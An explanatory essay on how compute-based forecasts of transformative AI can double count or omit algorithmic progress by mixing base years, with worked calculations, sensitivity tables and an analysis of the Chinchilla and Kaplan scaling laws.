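# Double counting algorithmic progress when AI compute estimates from different years are combined

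## How compute-based forecasts use a base year

Compute-based forecasting estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method treats computation as the main bottleneck. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projects when a developer could afford that much. Better training methods reduce the amount needed each year, and the forecaster has to count that improvement from the right starting date. Counting some years of it twice makes the forecast date too early.

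Forecasters measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on a computer chip. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that forecasters work in powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 2 OOMs are a factor of 100.

### The three parts of a forecast

Every compute-based forecast needs a compute requirement, which is the FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year. That year is called the base year.

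A compute-based forecast also needs a projection of physical compute, the FLOP that a training run actually performs. Forecasters multiply what a developer will spend on the run by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built a model of this kind in 2023. It put the cost of that year's largest run at $61 million and the FLOP bought per dollar at 4×10¹⁷, which gives about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Both inputs rise in later years, but spending levels off as it nears a ceiling set at a small share of world output.

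The last input is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods that lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. The progress multiplier is the factor by which algorithmic progress has cut this requirement between two stated years. If a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train with the methods of 2020 takes 10²³ FLOP with those of 2024, the multiplier from 2020 to 2024 is 10. Effective compute is physical compute times the progress multiplier since the base year. It equals the physical compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of the base year.

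The forecast date is the year in which effective compute passes the requirement. Write S for spending, F for FLOP per dollar, R(b) for the requirement with the algorithms of base year b, and M(b, t) for the progress multiplier from year b to year t. The condition is then:

S(t) × F(t) × M(b, t) > R(b)

Epoch draws the uncertain quantities from probability distributions, repeats the calculation many times, and estimates the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the share of runs in which the condition holds by then.

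Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. In 2029 a developer spends $20 billion on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so the run performs 2×10²⁸ FLOP, a fiftieth of the requirement. If algorithmic progress since 2023 has cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 100, the run's effective compute is 100 times its physical compute, or 2×10³⁰ FLOP. This passes the requirement, so the forecast date is 2029 if no earlier run passed it. The forecaster could instead divide the requirement by 100, which gives 10²⁸ FLOP with 2029 algorithms, and compare that with the run's physical compute. The date would be the same because the two comparisons are mathematically equivalent.

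Most forecasters project that the multiplier will grow exponentially at a steady rate, at least until it nears some limit. They state the pace either as a halving time for the requirement or as OOMs per year. A requirement that halves every two to three years falls by 0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year, and one that falls by 0.4 OOMs a year halves every nine months.

### Bio Anchors

Most of the work in such a forecast goes into estimating the compute requirement, because nobody has trained a transformative model whose compute could be measured. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. She used the human brain as evidence that some amount of computation is enough, and spread her credence over six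 hypotheses about what that amount is.

Two of the hypotheses count computation directly, over a human lifetime or over the whole evolution of nervous systems. The others start from how much computation the brain performs each second. Cotra's central figure for a transformative model is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thinking. In her three neural-network hypotheses, such a model has about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The amount of training data it would need comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. The three hypotheses differ in the effective horizon, Cotra's term for the length of experience that counts as one data point. The horizon is about a second if a model learns a skill from feedback on single words. It may be a year or more if the model has to see how a research project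 turns out, and each data point then takes proportionally more computation. Cotra described the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome hypothesis assumes the same brain-like rate of computation, but the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The probabilities below are Cotra's, and the medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary of her report.

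| Hypothesis | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Horizon of up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Horizon of up to about 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Horizon of up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
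| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

Brains did not become more efficient between 1980 and 2020, but Cotra's brain-based estimate still has a base year because she used the methods of 2020 to convert a biological quantity into a machine-learning one. Her central estimate for the brain itself is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she added an order of magnitude to reflect her judgement of how sophisticated 2020 architectures were compared with it. She took the ratio of computation to parameters from the largest networks of the time, and the data requirement from scaling laws of the same period. Repeating the exercise with another year's methods should give a different answer. Cotra notes that her distribution holds for 2020 architectures and algorithms, and that the distributions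 for later years should be lower.

To get from the 2020 requirement to a date, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varies with the hypothesis. She also assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, puts the date at the point when AI labs can spend as much as it costs to train a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks. When he wrote it, that cost was around a million trillion dollars. Cotra's median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

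Cotra said at the time that she had given the halving time less attention than any other part of the model. Her main source had found a halving about every 16 months on one image-classification task. She lengthened this because researchers can optimise a narrow benchmark more directly than a transformative model that nobody has built. Progress turned out to be faster than she assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumption of roughly 30% a year with Epoch figures, collected by John Crox, that show algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. On the same figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold, so algorithms contributed a little under half of the growth measured in OOMs. The progress multiplier is therefore one of the main influences on the forecast date,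 which makes the year from which a forecaster starts applying it important too.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Bio Anchors has many free variables and yields a range of requirements more than 20 OOMs wide. Their alternative, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates the requirement from the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, rather than from the brain.

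The law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The predicted loss has a floor above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between a model's loss and this floor measures how far the model's text departs from human text. The method works because this gap also determines how much text a judge must read to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge, who uses all the evidence in each token, the expected amount of text is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap roughly doubles the text needed.

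Human judges are slower than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's length by a slowdown factor and call the result the model's k-performance. They use chess to illustrate the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise a model's play, and almost all games end sooner, the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For transformative AI the task is scientific research, and the threshold is roughly the length of a scientific paper. Epoch estimates that an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and its median guess for the slowdown factor is 53. A model would therefore pass for a scientist over a whole paper once an ideal judge needed about 106 tokens to detect it. Solving the scaling law for compute at that point gives the FLOP required.

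Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP for the compute required, "using 2022 algorithms", with 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper bound. The calculation yields a soft upper bound, because a system can be very good at a task and still be easy to distinguish from a human, as Go programs are. Epoch's model allows for this by shifting the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time. On a logarithmic scale, each requirement keeps five-sevenths of its distance from that point, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰.

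Epoch started with a rate of algorithmic progress measured in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. It used a staff poll to adjust this rate for the kinds of model that might be transformative, and capped the total progress. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with 10% of the probability before 2025 and 10% after 2084. Epoch presented this forecast as an illustration of what extrapolation yields, not as its considered view.

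The method's inventors named several weaknesses. The required k-performance is largely intuition, and nobody had measured the slowdown factor. Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would prove useless for forecasting. Barnett and Besiroglu also note that the Chinchilla law applies only to the model and dataset in the paper that produced it. The law therefore describes one training recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser, data and size-to-data ratio of the models to which the researchers fitted it. A compute requirement calculated from the law applies to that recipe, whatever year the forecast begins.

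### Why a requirement needs a year

A compute requirement is incomplete without a base year, just as a price is incomplete without the year of its dollars. A requirement of 10³² FLOP is a harder target with 2023 algorithms than with 2020 algorithms, because developers get more out of each FLOP with the newer ones. Careful writers therefore state the year. Barnett's range above is labelled 2022, and a participant in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* gave an estimate centred on 10³² FLOP "using 2023 algorithms", with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs.

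To convert a compute requirement to a later base year, a forecaster divides it by the algorithmic progress multiplier between the two years, much as an economist uses a price index to adjust for inflation. There is no official index of algorithmic progress, and the result depends heavily on the rate the forecaster assumes. Suppose the requirement is 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If it halves every two to three years, it falls to between 3.5×10³¹ and 5×10³¹ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it falls to 3.7×10³⁰ FLOP.

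Restating the requirement for a new base year does not change the forecast date, as long as the multiplier also starts from that year. In the invented example above, suppose that algorithms improved tenfold between 2023 and 2026 and tenfold again by 2029. With 2026 as the base year, the requirement drops from 10³⁰ to 10²⁹ FLOP. The multiplier for 2029 drops from 100 to 10, so the effective compute of the 2029 run drops from 2×10³⁰ to 2×10²⁹ FLOP. The run still exceeds the requirement by a factor of two. In the condition for the forecast date, b must be the same year in the multiplier and the requirement.

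## The error and how far it moves a forecast

A forecaster who takes the requirement from one source and the progress multiplier from another can easily mix two different base years. The mistake is hard to spot because the result is still a plausible number of FLOP. Its effect on the forecast date is simple to calculate once both base years are known.

### Double counting and omission

In symbols, the conversion of a requirement from base year b to a later year t is:

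R(t) = R(b) ÷ M(b, t)

Multipliers for successive periods are multiplied together, so the multiplier from 2020 to 2025 is the multiplier from 2020 to 2022 times the one from 2022 to 2025. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of multiplier into a scaling law. It multiplies model size and training data by factors that grow exponentially with the time since a reference year. Training compute is roughly six times the product of size and data, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. In the reference year both factors equal 1, so effective compute equals actual compute. A compute requirement stated for 2022 algorithms therefore needs a multiplier that equals 1 in 2022.

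Suppose the requirement is 10³³ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. By 2025 they have improved by a factor of 27, so the requirement is 3.7×10³¹ FLOP. A forecaster who starts the multiplier in 2020 divides by 243 and gets 4.1×10³⁰ FLOP. In general:

R(2022) ÷ M(2020, t) = R(t) ÷ M(2020, 2022)

The forecaster double counts the progress made from 2020 to 2022, because the requirement already reflects it. That progress is ninefold here, so the forecaster's figure is too low by a factor of nine and remains so in every later year. This makes the forecast date too early.

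Omission is the reverse error. The forecaster leaves out progress made between the base year and the start of the projection, which makes the forecast date too late. Suppose the 10³³ FLOP requirement had been based on 2020 algorithms, and the forecaster started counting progress in 2022. The estimate for 2025 would be 3.7×10³¹ FLOP instead of the correct 4.1×10³⁰. These are the same two numbers as in the double-counting example, with right and wrong swapped, so identifying the error requires knowing the requirement's base year.

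A forecaster writing in 2026 who takes a compute requirement from an older paper can easily leave out the years in between by projecting algorithmic progress only from 2026 onwards. Starting from the present feels natural, but the older requirement doesn't account for progress made since it was estimated. If the requirement dates from 2022 and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, omitting those four years overstates the compute needed by a factor of 81.

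If the algorithmic progress multiplier starts before the compute requirement's base year, the forecaster counts some progress twice and the forecast date is too early. If it starts after the base year, the forecaster omits some progress and the date is too late. The direction of the error depends only on the order of these two years, not on when the forecast is published.

### From an overlap to a date

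Working in logarithms turns the crossing condition into a sum. Let the largest training run in year t₀ use C FLOP, and let physical compute grow by g OOMs a year and algorithmic progress add r OOMs a year. If the multiplier starts in year s, effective compute reaches the requirement when:

log₁₀ C + g(t − t₀) + r(t − s) = log₁₀ R(b)

Solving for t gives the forecast date:

t = [log₁₀ R(b) − log₁₀ C + g·t₀ + r·s] ÷ (g + r)

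The start year s appears once, multiplied by r. Moving it d years too early therefore brings the date forward by:

shift = d × r ÷ (g + r)

The mistaken start overstates effective compute by d × r OOMs. Effective compute grows by g + r OOMs a year, so the error moves the forecast date earlier by d × r / (g + r) years. For omission the formula is the same, but the date moves later. The shift doesn't depend on the compute requirement or the size of the largest run. As long as the growth rates hold, a two-year overlap moves the date by the same number of months whether the requirement is 10³³ or 10³⁶ FLOP.

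The ratio r ÷ (g + r) is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms. It is below 1 whenever physical compute is growing, so the shift is less than d under steady growth. A two-year overlap, for example, shifts the forecast by less than two years, because a developer would also have been buying more compute during those years, and the forecaster has counted that growth only once.

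Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy also uses separate growth rates for software, FLOP per dollar and spending. He expects software to improve by about 31% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs), once investors recognise what AI is worth. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to one run. Software's share of that growth rises from about 19% to 34%, so counting two years of software progress twice moves the forecast by about eight months instead of under five.

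A label such as "2022 algorithms" is ambiguous by up to a year, since it could mean the start or the end of 2022. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each model a fractional year based on its publication date. At current rates of growth, a year of ambiguity moves the forecast by about five months.

### An illustrative calculation

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year (0.48 OOMs).

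The requirement in this example is 10³³ FLOP with algorithms from the start of 2022, an invented figure within the central range that Barnett gave for 2022 algorithms. The largest run in mid-2025 is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 6.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the requirement.

With the correct start date, algorithms have improved for three and a half years by mid-2025, by a factor of 47, or 1.67 OOMs. This leaves 4.63 OOMs. Effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, so it closes the gap in 3.9 years, at about 2029.4, or June 2029.

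A forecaster who starts the multiplier in 2020 counts 5.5 years of progress by mid-2025. That is a factor of 421, or 2.62 OOMs, so only 3.68 OOMs seem to remain. Closing that gap takes 3.1 years, which puts the date at about 2028.6 (August 2028). The difference is 0.8 years, which matches the formula (2 × 0.48 ÷ 1.18).

The August 2028 run would use about 7.7×10²⁸ FLOP of physical compute. The true multiplier for algorithmic progress since 2022 would be about 1,450, so the run's effective compute would be 1.1×10³² FLOP, a ninth of the requirement. The mistaken forecast makes up the ninefold shortfall by counting progress from 2020 and 2021, which developers had already used.

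### The size of the shift at different rates

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Davidson followed Cotra's report in assuming slow progress for transformative models, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular domains gave doubling times of one to two years. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Anson Ho collected estimates for language models with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. His own best guess, which counts all training compute, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Researchers dispute how to measure these rates and whether one number can describe them.

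If physical compute grows fivefold a year, overlaps of two and six years have the following effects. A forecaster who combines a 2026 requirement with a multiplier that starts in 2020 has a six-year overlap.

| Algorithmic progress | OOMs a year | Overlap, d = 2 | Date too early by | Overlap, d = 6 | Date too early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 0.12 | 1.7× | 0.3 years | 5.3× | 0.9 years |
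| 2× a year | 0.30 | 4× | 0.6 years | 64× | 1.8 years |
| 3× a year | 0.48 | 9× | 0.8 years | 729× | 2.4 years |
| 10× a year | 1.00 | 100× | 1.2 years | 1,000,000× | 3.5 years |
| 50× a year | 1.70 | 2,500× | 1.4 years | 1.6×10¹⁰× | 4.3 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the size of the overlap much more than the shift in the forecast date. For a two-year overlap, going from the slowest rate to the fastest multiplies the error in the requirement by more than 1,400, but the error in the date by about five. Faster progress makes the error in the requirement larger, but it also shortens the time needed to make up an error of a given size. For the same reason, uncertainty in a single estimate of the rate has less effect on the date. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which over two years means an overlap of 3.3-fold to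 28-fold but a shift of between about six months and a year.

The million-fold entry for a six-year overlap is hard to believe as a description of past progress. Ho makes the same point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. At ten times a year, their compute efficiency should differ a million-fold, which he says "seems crazy" given how alike their algorithms look. He also thinks progress may have sped up recently, so a forecaster could reasonably use 3× a year up to 2026 and 10× afterwards. The double-counted progress then accumulates at the slower rate, while effective compute makes up for it at the faster rate, which cuts the shift for a six-year overlap from 3.5 years to 1.7.

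The size of the error depends on the rate the forecaster applied to the overlapping years, whether or not that rate was accurate. Double counting six years at Davidson's slow rate shifts the forecast by less than a year, even if real progress over those years was much faster. If a later reader replaces the slow rate with a modern one without changing the start year, the revision improves the forecast but also makes the double-counting error two to four times as large.

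### When growth slows or stops

The fivefold growth in compute may not last. Developers have been using more chips in parallel, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and that, on current trends, frontier runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Chip production is a second limit. Leading developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI notes that they may take a much larger share of the global total within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on the number of chips manufactured. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at about 2.5 times a year. If spending stopped rising, compute would still grow somewhat because chips are improving. On Epoch's figures, performance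 per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

Each of these limits makes the same overlap more expensive, because algorithms supply a larger share of the growth that remains. These are the shifts for algorithms that improve threefold a year:

| Physical compute grows by | What has changed | Shift, d = 2 | Shift, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Nothing | 0.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 3.6× a year | Runs stop getting longer | 0.9 years | 2.8 years |
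| 2.5× a year | Runs grow only as fast as AI chip sales | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5× a year | Spending stops rising | 1.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Not at all | Physical compute is flat | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |

If the slowdown arrives partway through the projection, the size of the error depends on the growth rate just before the true date, because the mistaken forecast skips that period. If spending in the illustrative calculation stops rising at the start of 2028, the correct date moves from 2029.4 to 2030.6. The double-counted date moves only from 2028.6 to 2029.1, so the gap between them widens from ten months to about a year and a half. Adding a realistic limit on spending to a model with the wrong start year therefore makes the error larger.

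A ceiling on algorithmic progress can either remove the error or make it worse, depending on how the forecaster defines the ceiling. In the forecast that Epoch AI built on the Direct Approach, the cap on the multiplier has a median of a little over 5 OOMs, which would take about 13 years to reach at 0.4 OOMs a year. The cap in this kind of model is a fixed value, so a multiplier that starts too early reaches it sooner, but the correct multiplier later reaches the same value. If the requirement is so high that the crossing comes after that, double counting doesn't change the date.

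The other case arises when the ceiling has a base year of its own. Suppose a researcher estimates that algorithms can never become more than 100,000 times as efficient as they were in 2020, and a forecaster applies that limit to a 2022 requirement. Algorithms had already made part of that gain by 2022. At threefold progress a year, the correct limit for a 2022 requirement is a ninth of the original, or about 11,000. The ninefold error is permanent, and once algorithms stop improving, only growth in physical compute can make up for it. That takes 1.4 years if physical compute grows fivefold a year, and five and a half years if it grows 1.49-fold. The slower rate is an exception to the rule that the shift is smaller than the overlap, since a two-year overlap moves the date by more than five years. In general, including in this case, the shift in years is the size of the overlap in OOMs divided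 by the OOMs of effective compute that developers add each year in the period before the crossing.

In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the work of researchers and chip designers makes software and hardware improve faster. He estimates that this shortens the last stage, from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, by a factor of about 2.5. This acceleration doesn't shrink the shift in the forecast if the speed of progress depends mainly on how much effective compute is still missing. In that case, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of nine starts further along the same path and skips the first 0.95 OOMs, which come before the acceleration begins and would take 0.8 years at today's pace.

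### Whether the error is too small to matter

People most often dismiss a base-year mistake because nobody knows the compute requirement to within a factor of nine anyway. A two-year overlap at threefold progress a year causes an error of that size, which is a little under one order of magnitude. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra said her estimate of the requirement ranged over about 22 orders of magnitude, so the error is about 4% of that range. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the model might be systematically too high or too low, she thought any such error was probably smaller than the uncertainty inside the model.

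The comparison is accurate, but the two quantities differ in kind. The 22 OOMs measure how far the true answer could lie from the middle of the distribution, on either side. Double counting shifts the whole distribution, so the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile of the forecast date all become earlier, by the same amount if growth is steady. Drawing more samples or narrowing the range with better evidence doesn't correct this, since every draw contains the same mistake.

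How much this changes a probability depends on the width of the distribution. Suppose the requirement in the illustrative calculation has a median of 10³³ FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The standard deviation of the date is then about 2.6 years. The probability that effective compute reaches the requirement before 2030 is 59% with the correct start and 70% with a 2020 start.

Some of those draws put transformative AI in years that have already passed without it, and a careful forecaster would discard them. Without dates earlier than October 2026, the probabilities are 52% and 62%, and the medians are half a year apart instead of 0.8 years. Discarding these draws corrects part of the error because double counting puts more of the distribution in the past.

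The objection is stronger when the distribution is much wider. If Cotra's 22 OOMs are taken as a 90% interval around the same median, the standard deviation is 6.7 OOMs. For a forecaster who starts in 2020 and discards the dates that have passed, the probability of reaching the requirement before 2030 then rises only from 32% to 36%. Few decisions depend on a difference of four percentage points. At the same rates, a six-year overlap would count three times as much progress twice, which would be harder to ignore.

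Cotra's own forecast shows that a wide distribution doesn't necessarily protect against error. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those that are now typical, according to Astral Codex Ten, which attributes the error to one large underestimate of algorithmic progress, compounded by smaller errors that "all shared the same direction". Those errors made the date too late, while double counting makes it too early. In both cases, small errors in the same direction add up, and a wide distribution doesn't reveal them.

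Even so, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress often affects a forecast more than a wrong start year does. With everything else in the illustrative calculation unchanged, progress of 2× a year gives a date of 2030.7 and 10× a year gives 2027.1. That is a difference of 3.6 years, while the two-year overlap moves the date by ten months. The effect is larger in Davidson's model. His median year for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work was 2043, but when John Crox reran the model with Epoch's measured growth rates, the result was 2030, and no plausible overlap could have caused that 13-year change.

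The error matters least when algorithmic progress is slow, the overlap is a year or two, and the forecaster reports only a decade. It also stops mattering when the date depends on something other than compute, such as a legal limit on training runs. It matters most for short forecasts. When the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³³, the same calculation gives a correct date of 2026.9 and a double-counted date of 2026.1, which has already passed. If transformative AI doesn't appear on schedule, the forecaster might then decide that the requirement was too low or that compute is the wrong thing to measure, when the only mistake was the start year.

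Two researchers who agree on the requirement and on every growth rate will still produce forecasts ten months apart if one starts the multiplier in 2020 and the other in 2022. Uncertainty about the requirement can't explain that gap, because both use the same estimate. The gap comes from the start years, which the researchers can look up, unlike the rate of progress or the true requirement.

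## What a scaling law fitted after 2020 already contains

The ninefold overlap in the illustrative calculation assumes threefold progress a year for two years. A forecaster can also look at how language-model training changed between 2020 and 2022, and work out which of those changes are already reflected in a compute requirement based on a 2022 scaling law. The best-documented change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data.

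### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and the training runs from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted one formula to the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

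The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18%. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and doubling the parameters cuts it by 21%. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, and doubling the tokens cuts it by 18%.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Each parameter requires roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can therefore double the data only by halving the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and all three suggested that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion as the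 budget grows.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

All five constants come from one training recipe. The models were dense Transformers, in which every parameter is used to process every token. The training data was MassiveText, which is a little over half web pages and 30% books, with smaller amounts of news, code and Wikipedia. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, fell tenfold on a schedule matched to the length of the run. A developer who changed any of these would expect different constants.

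Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code, and the best split hardly changed. But that part estimates only how the split changes with the budget, so it is no evidence that E, A and B carry over to other data.

The law's base year is the year of the recipe, so the requirement that Epoch AI calculated from it in 2023 has a base year of 2022. Fitting the same formula to later runs can give it a later base year. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) fits it to the experiments that Meta ran for its 2024 model Llama 3. A requirement calculated from those constants would have a base year of 2024, not 2026.

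### Why the 2020 law gave different advice

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also studied how to split a compute budget between model size and data, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. In the Chinchilla study, both powers are close to 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's result implies a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times more data, while Chinchilla's implies about 32 times more of each.

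The developers of the next large models mostly used extra compute to make the models larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes both models as undertrained by the Chinchilla paper's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Researchers disagree about why the two studies differ. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the training schedule. Kaplan's team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and recorded the loss at points along the way. A run planned to stop at one of those points would have reached a lower loss, so the method overstates the loss of short runs.

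Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that most of the difference arises because Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are the tables that turn each token in the vocabulary into numbers the network can process. They are a negligible part of a large model but make up half of one with about 20 million parameters, and Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion.

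Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left the embeddings out of the parameter count, and simulated models across Kaplan's range of sizes. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the simulated exponent was 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed that it would lower the exponent.

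Training data may also explain part of the gap between the two laws. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the web version of the analysis by Xu and colleagues, notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported exponents of 0.73 and 0.27 on a variant of OpenWebText2, a web dataset similar to the one Kaplan's team used. Pearce and Song describe DeepSeek's results as showing that cleaner text favours larger models, but they think data explains less of the gap than parameter counting does. If they are wrong, Kaplan's advice was closer to correct for the text his team used, and the two laws differ partly because they describe different training recipes.

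### What the better split was worth

The Chinchilla formula gives a way to estimate how much compute GPT-3 would have saved with a better split. GPT-3's training run took about 6 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹ = 3.15×10²³ FLOP. With its size and data, the formula gives:

1.69 + 406.4/(1.75×10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3×10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002

This is the loss of a GPT-3-sized model trained with DeepMind's recipe, and may differ from the loss OpenAI measured. The data term is about four times as large as the model-size term, so the model was too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

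The cheapest run with the same loss keeps the two terms adding up to 0.312 but makes N × D as small as possible. At that point, making the model 1% bigger and the data 1% smaller leaves both the compute and the loss unchanged. The bigger model lowers the size term by 0.34%, and the smaller dataset raises the data term by 0.28%. These changes cancel when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term, which splits the 0.312 into 0.141 for size and 0.171 for data. Solving each term gives:

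N = (406.4/0.141)^(1/0.34) = 15 billion parameters

D = (410.7/0.171)^(1/0.28) = 1.18 trillion tokens

The run takes 6 × N × D = 1.06×10²³ FLOP. Using the published constants, the better split of compute between parameters and training tokens therefore reduces compute by a factor of 3.0 compared with GPT-3.

That figure depends on constants that turned out to be inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and the original team confirmed this.

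The table repeats the GPT-3 calculation with each set of constants.

| | Published | Unrounded | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Parameters in the cheapest run | 15 billion | 20 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens in the cheapest run | 1.18 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
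| FLOP in the cheapest run | 1.06×10²³ | 1.31×10²³ | 1.92×10²³ |
| Saving compared with GPT-3 | 3.0× | 2.4× | 1.6× |

The refit is the most reliable of the three because it fits the recovered data best, and its best split of about 20 tokens per parameter matches both the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and the results of the paper's other two methods. The original fit implies about 70. So 1.6 is the best estimate of the saving for GPT-3, and 3.0 is probably too high. The saving also varies with the run. For Gopher, which was bigger and had fewer tokens per parameter, it is 2.0 on the refit and 3.9 on the published constants.

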